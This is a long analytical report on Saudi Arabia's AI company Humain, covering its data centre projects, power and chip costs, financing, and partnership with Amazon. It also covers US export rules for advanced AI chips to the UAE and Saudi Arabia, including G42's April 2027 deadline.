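Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia wants income that doesn't depend on oil, and Humain's owners want it to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI. They also want a domestic AI industry staffed by Saudis. Amazon has promised to train 100,000 Saudi citizens in cloud computing and AI, and to support a separate programme for 10,000 women.

In its announcement with Humain, Amazon cited a projection that AI would contribute $130 billion to the Saudi economy by 2030. Most of that gain would have to come from businesses and ministries using AI, which they could do with compute rented from another country. The projection is therefore a better argument for adopting AI than for building gigawatts of data centres, which employ few people once built.

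Aramco has a more specific interest, since it has a lot of drilling and geological data to analyse and strong reasons to keep that data in Saudi Arabia. Its chief executive, Amin Nasser, said that technology had brought the company $11.3 billion in value since 2023, with AI responsible for a significant portion, though this is Aramco's own measure. Aramco could fill a useful share of Humain's early data centres even if no foreign customers came.

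### How much cheap power and land are worth

Electricity is the easier advantage to quantify. Saudi industry has for years paid about 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour (kWh), while the average American industrial customer pays around 8 cents. A data centre needs power for cooling as well as for its IT equipment. According to Nexithon Technologies, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, asks the projects it finances to aim for total consumption of no more than 1.4 times the IT load. For a data centre with 100 MW of IT load, the saving would be roughly as follows.

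100 MW × 1.4 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.23 billion kWh a year

1.23 billion kWh × $0.032 ≈ $39 million a year

The saving is substantial, but chips cost far more. At the $19 million per megawatt that Mistral borrowed, 100 MW of chips would cost $1.9 billion, or $380 million a year over a five-year life. Cheaper electricity saves about a tenth of that, and the extra cooling needed in the Saudi climate reduces the saving. Solar power could increase it. In 2021 the developers of the Shuaibah solar plant agreed to sell electricity for 1.04 cents per kWh, a record low at the time. But a data centre runs all night, so it would also need batteries or gas.

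The price of land hardly affects the cost of a data centre. The planned French campus at Fouju has 70 hectares for 1.4 GW, or 5 hectares per 100 MW. Even at $1 million a hectare, the land for 100 MW would cost $5 million. Humain's next 100 MW building in Riyadh should cost about $1 billion before chips, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

A fast grid connection is worth more to Humain than cheap power. If a company has already bought $1.9 billion of chips that will last five years, each month it waits for a connection wastes about $32 million, nearly as much as cheap Saudi power saves in a year. The 211 government plots near substations that Humain found in 2025 could therefore be its best asset. They would let it avoid the connection delays that hold up data centres elsewhere, provided the substations have the spare capacity and Humain builds there soon.

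### What Humain has announced and what is running

Humain announces buildings, chip purchases and customers separately, so the same megawatt can appear in several announcements. The rows below probably overlap and shouldn't be added together.

| Project | Capacity | Chips | Customer | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain Cloud | Present size not stated; about 35 MW planned by mid-2027 | Nvidia B300 | Ministry of Commerce and others | Running, September 2026 |
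| Venture with AMD and Cisco | Present size not stated; up to 250 MW more | AMD MI355X | Not named | Running, September 2026; expansion planned from 2027 |
| Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first batch | Not named | Under construction in 2025; opening planned for second quarter of 2026, not confirmed |
| xAI data centre | 500 MW | Nvidia | xAI | Announced November 2025 |
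| Amazon AI Zone, Riyadh | Up to 150,000 accelerators | Nvidia GB300 and Amazon Trainium | Amazon's and Humain's customers | Announced November 2025 |
| Project Halo | 2 GW | Not stated | Luma AI | Announced November 2025 |
| Oxagon, first part | 100 MW of a 360 MW phase | Not stated | Nebius, up to 50 MW under a preliminary agreement | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | B300 and Vera Rubin | 50 MW for an unnamed US customer | Planned, October 2026 |
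| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Not stated | Not named | Out to tender, October 2026 |

Humain's own cloud uses Nvidia's B300 chips. The Ministry of Commerce runs inspections, fraud detection and business registration on it, and Humain says customers already use more than 90% of the cluster, Middle East AI News reported in September 2026. That is a good sign, but Humain did not say how many chips the cluster has, and a small cluster is much easier to fill than a gigawatt of capacity.

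Humain was also serving customers with some AMD chips by then, through a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco. The venture plans to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and reach 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

Qualcomm, an American chip company better known for phone processors, is a third supplier to Humain. Together they set a target of 200 MW in 2026, with the software company Adobe as the first customer. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* describes the delivery of the first racks. Even if each accelerator drew one kilowatt, a generous estimate, all 1,024 would use about 1 MW, or 0.5% of the target.

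The Riyadh and Dammam sites have probably fallen behind. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that both would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each. But as of September 2026, Humain planned to have only about 35 MW of its AI cloud running by mid-2027. The buildings could be finished but mostly empty, or in use by other tenants, though Humain would have had good reason to announce an opening in either case.

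The 14 MW of B300 chips in the Nvidia expansion of October 2026 should start to arrive in the fourth quarter of that year, and the 70 MW of Vera Rubin chips in 2027. The Vera Rubin capacity consists of 50 MW for an American customer that The National did not name, with a target date of June 2027, and 20 MW for Humain Cloud, which should follow in July or August. Humain still had to reach final agreements for both Vera Rubin projects.

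EconoTimes points out that Humain did not say whether the 84 MW adds to its earlier targets. Some of it appears not to. If the 14 MW of B300 chips is also for Humain Cloud, the cloud's share of the expansion is 34 MW, almost the same as the 35 MW that Humain announced in September. Only the 50 MW for the American customer, about 60% of the expansion, would then be new.

Two announcements from November 2025 are much larger. At a forum in Washington, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would develop a 500 MW data centre with Humain, using Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Humain and Nvidia also announced plans there for up to 600,000 chips over three years. At 320 GPUs per megawatt, the full 600,000 would need nearly 1.9 GW, Humain's entire 2030 target at the time. But Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000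 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that some of them would go to the United States, where the Saudi advantages in land and electricity don't apply.

### Oxagon and its first customer

Humain and the developer DataVolt began building the first 100 MW of their data centre at Oxagon around the end of August 2026, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is the industrial city within Neom, the kingdom's $500 billion development on the Red Sea. The site has industrial zoning, and its undersea cables to Europe and Africa should help it serve customers outside the Gulf.

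The project has shrunk or slowed since DataVolt signed its first agreement with Neom in February 2025. The plan then was for a 1.5 GW first phase, operating by 2028, for about $5 billion. The entire campus is now planned at 1.5 GW, the first phase is 360 MW, and only 100 MW is scheduled for 2028. The original budget was unrealistic for finished data centres, since it came to $3.3 million per megawatt, a third of the estimate for the building in Riyadh.

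Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to take up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says the site will open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, which fits MEED's date if the full 100 MW is ready in 2028. If the agreement becomes final, Humain will have a customer that is also a competitor, because Nebius and Humain Cloud both rent out GPUs.

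Humain is already preparing a far larger campus, with about as much capacity as its entire 2034 target. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September that Humain had chosen an infrastructure contractor for the 6 GW site on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which means the contractor helps plan the work before the two sides settle the design and price. The appointment shows that Humain is spending money on planning, but the campus shouldn't count as capacity under construction.

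### Amazon as partner and rival

Amazon plans two separate operations in Saudi Arabia. One is an ordinary cloud region, a group of data centres that Amazon owns and runs itself and that offers its usual services. In March 2024 Amazon promised to invest more than $5.3 billion in the cloud region and open it in 2026. At the end of August 2026 the project was "ready to launch this year", according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

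The other is the AI Zone in Riyadh, which Amazon is planning with Humain. It would hold up to 150,000 accelerators, a term that covers both Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's own Trainium chips. If all 150,000 were Nvidia GPUs, they would need about 470 MW and cost around $9 billion at the price implied by Mistral's loan. In May 2025 Amazon and Humain said they would invest "more than $5 billion" together, so either the plan has grown or Amazon expects to use many of its own, cheaper chips.

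The two operations can coexist because they mostly sell different things. A Saudi retailer that wants to host its website and customer database would use the region. A company in Saudi Arabia or abroad that needs thousands of chips to train a model would use the AI Zone. Humain is also joining Amazon's reseller programme, so it can sell Amazon's services to Saudi customers and earn a margin.

Amazon gets a partner that can find land and power quickly and is owned by the same state as many of Amazon's potential customers. Humain gets Amazon's software, which would take many years to copy, and access to Amazon's customers abroad. Amazon became Humain's preferred AI partner worldwide and is helping to develop ALLaM and a marketplace where government bodies can find AI agents.

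Humain and Amazon compete for some business. For example, a Saudi bank that wants an Arabic chatbot can run one on Humain Cloud or use Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' models through one interface. Humain would usually earn more by selling its own cloud, but it can sell Amazon's immediately without buying chips. Because Amazon's cloud is easier to sell, Humain could gradually come to sell mostly that, particularly if its own capacity stays small.

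Humain's partnership with Amazon also weakens its claim to legal sovereignty. Where Amazon manages the machines and can retrieve customers' data, the CLOUD Act applies as it would in an Amazon region. A ministry that wants to avoid this would have to stay on Humain's own cloud.

### Investing in future customers

Humain also buys shares in AI companies and asks them to use its data centres. In November 2025 it led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American developer of video models. Luma agreed to become a customer of Project Halo, a planned 2 GW cluster in Saudi Arabia. In early 2026 Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, which had announced its Saudi data centre a few months earlier.

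Amin has made this a general rule for a $10 billion venture capital fund that he hopes to launch by the end of 2026. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. Hancock reports that the fund will invest only in companies that commit to running some of their computing in Saudi Arabia or employing people there.

Suppose Humain invests $100 million in a start-up, which agrees to spend $60 million of it on Humain's Saudi compute over three years. Humain's revenue rises by $60 million, all of it from its own investment. The deal could still be good for Humain if its shares in the start-up gain value or the start-up remains a customer after the three years. Microsoft and Amazon did this before Humain, investing in AI developers that then spent heavily on their clouds.

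Sales tied to an investment are weak evidence of demand. A start-up might accept Saudi data centres as a condition of the investment and leave when the commitment ends. Luma is also too small to support Project Halo by itself. At $10 million per megawatt for the building and $19 million for the chips, 2 GW would cost about $58 billion, more than sixty times what Luma raised in the whole round. Unless Project Halo finds much larger customers, it will be much smaller than planned.

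Nebius is a more encouraging case because Humain doesn't appear to have invested in it to secure the relationship. The unnamed American customer might also be more encouraging, depending on who it is.

### Foreign law on Saudi soil

Many foreign companies would hesitate to keep confidential data in Saudi Arabia, where they would be subject to Saudi courts and security agencies. The proposed Global AI Hub Law is meant to deal with this by letting foreign law govern certain data stored in the kingdom. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft that proposed three types of hub.

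- A private hub would be a data centre for the exclusive use of a foreign government, under that government's law. This resembles the "data embassy" that Estonia keeps in Luxembourg, with copies of its state records.
- An extended hub would belong to a company that serves its own customers under the law of a foreign country, after that country has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- A virtual hub would be a service within an ordinary Saudi data centre. The customer's data would come under the law of a foreign state approved by the Saudi authorities, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that state's orders.

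In the last case, a German insurer could store its claims records at Oxagon and remain under German law. If a German court ordered the insurer to produce a file, a Saudi court would help. A Saudi investigator seeking the same file would have to follow German procedures.

This is almost the reverse of SecNumCloud. France tries to keep foreign law away from data on French soil because it wants to protect its own state's data, while Saudi Arabia would let foreign law apply to data in the kingdom to attract foreign customers. The Saudi law would help Humain most with European and Asian customers, because an American company in the kingdom already has to obey American orders for its data, though it would gain some protection from Saudi ones.

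The law could not remove the physical risk, because the Saudi state would still control the land, the electricity and the police. A foreign customer would have to trust the state to respect the agreement during a serious dispute. The kingdom would have a strong commercial reason to do so, since a single raid on a hub would frighten away other foreign customers. Customers who encrypt their data and keep the keys in their own country would have less to worry about.

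The regulator's consultation closed in May 2025, when the law was still a proposal. Before relying on the law, a foreign company would need to confirm that it is in force and that the company's own country qualifies. Until then, ordinary Saudi law applies.

### The November 2026 loans

Infra's two loans are Humain's most concrete state financing since Aramco's purchase. According to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026), one loan provides up to $293.3 million for the 25 MW of GPUs, and the other provides up to $373.3 million for the grid works sized for 1 GW.

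$293.3 million ÷ 25 MW ≈ $11.7 million per MW for chips

$373.3 million ÷ 1,000 MW ≈ $0.37 million per MW for the grid

The simplest explanation for the larger grid loan is probably that it makes sense to build the grid early and buy the chips once there are customers. Connecting a megawatt costs about a thirtieth as much as the loan for filling it with chips, and a substation lasts for decades while a GPU is out of date within a few years. If the customers never come, Infra will have paid for some idle substations, a much smaller loss than a gigawatt of idle GPUs. Nexithon Technologies instead argues that the larger loan is a sign that the kingdom expects power connections to become scarcer than chips.

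The chip loan probably doesn't cover the full price of the chips. Infra is lending about $37,000 for each of the roughly 8,000 GPUs that 25 MW can power, compared with about $60,000 per GPU in Mistral's loan. Humain may be paying the rest from Aramco's cash.

The loans grew out of a non-binding agreement in January 2026 for up to $1.2 billion to support 250 MW of capacity, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The signed loans amount to more than half of that maximum but pay for chips for only a tenth of the capacity. Neither side has disclosed the interest rate, the loans' length or how much Humain has drawn.

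Infra's published conditions are stricter than one might expect from a state lender. Before the financing closes, customers must have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or be in advanced negotiations for it. "Advanced negotiations" can be interpreted loosely, but such a condition would explain why Humain is keen to announce preliminary agreements such as the one with Nebius.

### Raising money outside the state

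At the same $29 million per megawatt for buildings and chips as Project Halo, Humain's 3 GW target would cost about $87 billion. Aramco's cash and the two loans total $3.3 billion, enough for a little over 110 MW. Humain could cut the cost to about $30 billion by supplying only the buildings and letting tenants bring their own chips. The lack of funding therefore pushes Humain to act as a landlord, although its owners want it to cover the full stack.

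PIF is unlikely to pay for all this. It has about $900 billion in assets, but it also has to finance Neom and many other projects, and it can't easily raise cash by selling a city that is still being built. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has said explicitly that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign".

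Aramco's investment helps PIF more than it helps the state as a whole. The Saudi government depends heavily on Aramco's dividends, and Aramco can't pay out money it has put into Humain. Infra is a state lender, so Humain needs private or foreign investors if the kingdom is to spend less in total.

Humain hopes to set up a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. People familiar with the plan said the fund would help finance 250 MW that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi IT contractor, and that the capacity could eventually reach 1 GW, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). Al Moammar's contract is worth a little over $2.3 billion, so the fund could cover it in full. At a little over $9 million per megawatt, the contract probably covers the buildings and their equipment but not the AI chips, which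 Humain or its tenants would have to finance separately.

Nexithon Technologies also mentions an initial $3 billion campus with AirTrunk, a data centre developer owned by the American investment firm Blackstone. An experienced foreign developer would bring expertise as well as capital, but it would want tenants before building much.

Amin's larger plan is to list Humain's shares in both Riyadh and New York by 2029, and he has started assembling a team to prepare. A listing would raise money that Humain never has to repay, and audited accounts could persuade banks to lend to it more cheaply. Davis warns that the timing is difficult because Humain would still be midway through construction in 2029, with most of its spending ahead.

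Humain would also have to answer questions in its accounts that it can currently avoid. Investors will want to know how many megawatts are running, how much revenue comes from Aramco, Saudi ministries and companies in which Humain holds shares, and how much comes from customers with no other connection to it. Humain said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had not delayed its timetable, but it has published too little about its working data centres for outsiders to check.

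Mohammed Soliman, who directs AI and compute infrastructure at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, thinks Humain has a second reason to seek outside investors. He argues that they would prepare Humain for an arrangement with Washington like G42's, which would help secure its supply of American chips. That may well influence which investors Humain chooses, but the company faces a bill of tens of billions of dollars and would need outside money even if it could buy chips freely.

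## American chip export rules and the demand that G42 become a US company

Humain and G42 can get land, power and much of their money at home, but they have needed the US government's permission to buy American chips. In early 2025 the United States was about to cap how many chips the Gulf states could import. By July 2026 it was letting G42 buy as many as it could pay for, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep buying without a cap after that, G42 has to become an American company or persuade the US government to approve it again.

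### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued what became known as the AI diffusion rule. According to the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the rule covered advanced chips and the weights (the files needed to run a copy of a model) of some closed models.

The rule sorted the world into three tiers. France and 17 other close partners faced few limits. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the middle tier, with countries such as Israel, Singapore and Poland. Companies there could get chips only under an individual licence or through a company in an American authorisation programme for data centres. The rule also set a basic cap, estimated at the time at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country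 over three years. China and Russia, in the third tier, stayed under much tighter restrictions.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would repeal the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

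BIS also promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Fourteen months later, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was not enforcing against most countries. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notice to Congress that such a policy requires.

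After the withdrawal, earlier Biden-era controls still required government approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

### The US-UAE framework and the reported quota

President Trump travelled to the Gulf that week, and the American and Emirati governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI. In it, the UAE promised to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

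The framework's best-known term is a chip quota that neither government has published. The UAE may import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year from 2025 to 2027, according to an article by the Gulf business site AGBI, reposted by MEXC. Patel and colleagues reported that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

500,000 × 20% = 100,000 chips a year for G42

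500,000 − 100,000 = 400,000 chips a year for American companies

Just Security also mentions 100,000 chips a year, but as the number G42 had sought in earlier discussions rather than one it had a right to buy. At 320 GPUs per megawatt, G42's share would fill about 310 MW of new data centres each year, and the American companies' share would fill 1,250 MW. The full quota would fill the 5 GW campus in a little over three years.

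The quota was only a ceiling, and sellers still needed a licence. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025) reported that the administration had apparently left G42 out of the first round, a deal to export chips to a few companies in the UAE. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the security measures to own such chips as well as house them.

### The November 2025 approvals

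G42 and Humain got their first large approvals the next month, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised purchases equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. This could mean 35,000 in total, but Just Security describes enough chips for a 100 MW data centre in each country, which implies 35,000 for each company.

The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance. The department didn't specify the requirements. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute, which supports the exports, called for the department to publish them as part of a clear roadmap for the region. The approvals reportedly had a financial condition too, since the department acted only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges.

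For G42, 35,000 chips were about a third of its reported yearly share and too few for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring that capacity online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). But 200 MW needs between 64,000 and 103,000 GPUs, so the approved chips would have filled a little over half of it at best. G42 needed another approval, or American partners that brought their own chips.

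Deliveries were slow. Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. Before the rules changed in July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size. Just Security attributes the delays to concerns across the American bureaucracy, including worries in Congress about the UAE's relationship with China.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, its category for trusted partners, which includes France, Japan and South Korea. Until then the UAE had been in the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). The full rule appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

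BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support during Operation Epic Fury. This was the American name for the strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW.

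For most countries, A:5 status means BIS doesn't require a licence for advanced AI chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients. A start-up in Dubai therefore can't buy a rack of GB300s without a licence unless BIS adds it to the list, although a start-up in Paris can.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods, including military items | End date |
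|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Eligible for a broad licence exception | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | Not eligible for that exception | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Eligible for a broad licence exception | None stated |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not eligible for that exception | Not applicable |
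| Other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS approves them | Not eligible for that exception, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The government's approval doesn't cover state-owned corporations, so a fund such as Mubadala would have to apply separately. Khazna, G42's data centre builder, isn't named either, and only the American companies' approval extends to all their subsidiaries. Khazna can presumably still house chips that G42 or Microsoft buys, but it may need a licence to buy its own.

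The rule does not limit the number of chips, so it would not stop G42 from importing more than 100,000 a year. According to its text, the rule is consistent with the May 2025 framework, so the two governments may still be observing the quota.

### The April 2027 deadline

The rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027" or apply again for approval. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note by Egan, Leiter and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April. The rule's date is 270 days after it took effect, but the lawyers may have counted nine calendar months instead.

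Becoming a US company may not be enough for G42 to keep its approval. Under a note to the list, the approval will expire automatically on 6 April unless BIS announces otherwise, and the note contains no exception for a company that has met the condition. G42 would probably need BIS to extend the approval or move the company to the list of American companies.

If G42 missed the deadline, it would keep the chips it already has. It could ask to stay on the list, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. It could also go back to applying for ordinary licences. OpenAI and Oracle could keep importing chips for Stargate UAE, because their approvals have no end date. But if G42 owns the chips there, as Epoch AI thinks, the partners might have to transfer later purchases to Oracle.

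The uncertainty is already a problem for G42, which has to plan buildings years before it fills them. A bank asked to finance a data centre that opens in 2028 will want to know whether the centre's owner can still buy chips then.

### What would count as a US company?

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, Bloomberg had reported that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but had made no final decision. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. G42 told Bloomberg that it doesn't comment on confidential discussions, TNW reported. No deal had become public by early December.

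BIS doesn't define "U.S. company" in the rule. Possible tests include where the company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters, who owns most of it and who controls it. Suppose G42 creates a parent company in Delaware and American funds buy 51% of it. Sheikh Tahnoon's investment firm keeps 49%, he remains chairman, and the executives stay in Abu Dhabi. The new G42 would be American by incorporation and ownership, but not by headquarters. Control would depend on the shareholders' agreement. If the American funds were passive and the sheikh could appoint the chief executive, it would be hard to argue that Americans controlled the company.

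BIS's rule calls the approved American firms "U.S.-headquartered". To decide whether a company counts as Chinese, BIS looks at the headquarters of both the company and its ultimate parent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If BIS applied the same test to G42, opening a head office in Washington wouldn't help while an Abu Dhabi firm remained the parent. But Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which suggests that the governments are thinking about who owns the shares.

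France's SecNumCloud rules set exact caps on foreign shareholdings and are much clearer than BIS's rules. BIS has left itself free to accept or reject almost any company structure, so negotiations between the US and UAE governments will probably decide the outcome, rather than a legal test.

Becoming a US company would give G42 a more secure supply of chips, but it would also let American investigators use the CLOUD Act to demand customer data from Core42 directly. Core42 could then no longer present itself as outside American jurisdiction.

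American ownership still wouldn't guarantee the supply of chips, so TNW goes too far in arguing that it "converts a licence into a property right". BIS made the July rule without asking for public comments, and it could remove a company from the list in the same way. American shareholders would make removal harder politically but not legally, though that political protection may matter a lot to G42.

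### Saudi Arabia and France

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE is the first Arab country to be placed in export group A:5. Saudi Arabia is still in group D:4, so Humain needs a licence for its advanced chips. The approval it received in November 2025 covered about 110 MW of GPUs. The 3 GW it wants by 2030 would take about 960,000 GPUs at the usual ratio of chips to power, 27 times as many as that approval covered.

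American companies also need licences for chips they send to Saudi Arabia. Amazon can ship GPUs to its data centre in Abu Dhabi without a BIS licence, but not to the AI Zone it is planning with Humain in Riyadh. If Amazon had spare chips and wanted to install them quickly, it would have a reason to choose the UAE. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment and doubts the difference can last.

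France has the easiest position of the three, but it depends on BIS not fully enforcing its own rules. The regulations still require a licence for the most advanced chips everywhere, including France. BIS enforces this only for countries in certain restricted groups and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate. Mistral therefore needs no licence in practice, while a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Paris would need one. MGX's stake in the Fouju campus doesn't trigger the requirement, because the UAE isn't under an American arms embargo.

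BIS could end this policy with little warning, since it rests on a decision not to enforce an existing rule. That seems unlikely while the administration wants to sell more chips abroad. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that companies had asked whether the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms still applied, which shows that the arrangement confuses companies that have to follow it.

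### The case for selling the chips

Supporters argue that the United States will stay ahead in AI if other countries build on its technology. David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, made this case in Washington in June 2026, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. He said that widely used technology becomes "the incumbent technology everyone uses" and that its users find it hard to leave. The Middle East Institute also argues that the United States needs partners abroad if it is to build more total compute than China.

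G42's break with Huawei is good evidence that access to American technology can lead companies to drop Chinese suppliers. It is weaker evidence for removing the licence requirement, because G42 dropped Huawei while it still needed American permission.

Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in Biden's White House, objects that exports to the UAE worsen a severe chip shortage and slow AI development in the United States, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). BIS says the rule won't hinder American data centre construction, citing the UAE's promise of matching investments. That money can pay for buildings and power, but it doesn't produce more chips, and new data centres in Texas will compete with Abu Dhabi for the same GPUs. McGuire's objection would mostly no longer apply if Nvidia could meet all its orders.

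### Could China still use them?

Some critics worry that companies in the UAE will pass chips on to China. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, links this concern partly to the UAE's history as a base for evading sanctions and export controls. BIS replies in the rule that the UAE now has an effective system of trade controls and that an American export control officer works there with local authorities.

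BIS has few people to check this. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress four days after the rule took effect that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for money to increase enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. He also mentioned a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through South-East Asia. Stealing from Stargate UAE would be difficult, though, because its GPUs come in racks that weigh more than a tonne each, and OpenAI and Oracle would soon notice if some went missing. Diverting chips through a small reseller would be easier, and the July rule still requires a licence for unlisted companies.

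Remote access is a more serious concern. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Abu Dhabi over the internet and trains a model on them, no chip crosses a border, so BIS has no new export to license. BIS could previously forbid such rentals as a condition of the original licence. Just Security argues that these limits disappeared for the approved companies when they stopped needing licences.

The requirement that "all end users" be on the approved list probably doesn't prevent this, because BIS can't have meant to count every cloud customer as an end user. If it did, Core42 could rent its new chips only to government agencies and a handful of American companies. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply under the approval. They would help if a cloud provider knew that a customer was working on weapons, but less if the customer was a Chinese software company training an ordinary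 chatbot.

G42 has responded to American concerns mainly by agreeing to monitoring. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the company had agreed to build a system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. He called it "unprecedented", and The National (2026) quotes him as saying the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has stressed the need for verifiable controls. According to Combs (2026), after the July rule he called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security.

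A working monitoring system of this kind would be better than a written promise, because officials could see a suspicious customer while its job was running. But the system covers only the clusters that G42 owns, and the July rule doesn't make it a condition of G42's approval. G42 has good reason to cooperate until April 2027, when it may need BIS's approval again. If the US government wants the monitoring to continue after that, making it a published requirement would be safer.

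### The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi

Another objection concerns financial ties between the UAE and the people who made the decision. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, his family's cryptocurrency company. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in a statement that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of the company (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake a year after the purchase.

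MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. USD1 is a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer typically backs it with dollars or government debt and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

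Warren called the July rule "corrupt". A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists at least ten administration decisions that benefited the UAE after the investment. Kessler testified that he hadn't discussed the export rules with World Liberty or the president's family, but he didn't say whether Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had. Two House Democrats wrote to Lutnick in August to ask whether he had, and how the UAE had changed its conduct to justify the upgrade (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

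Helberg denies that the UAE bought special access, arguing that the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. The November approvals support him, since Humain and G42 received the same allowance on the same day. They don't explain why only the UAE got better terms in July, though its role in the war with Iran might. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the family's finances had influenced it, but a regulation would be unlikely to mention such influence.

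BIS gives reasons for the UAE's new status and sets out a procedure for companies that want to join the approved list. It also promises, without giving a reason, to look favourably on applications involving MGX, which isn't on the list.

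## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

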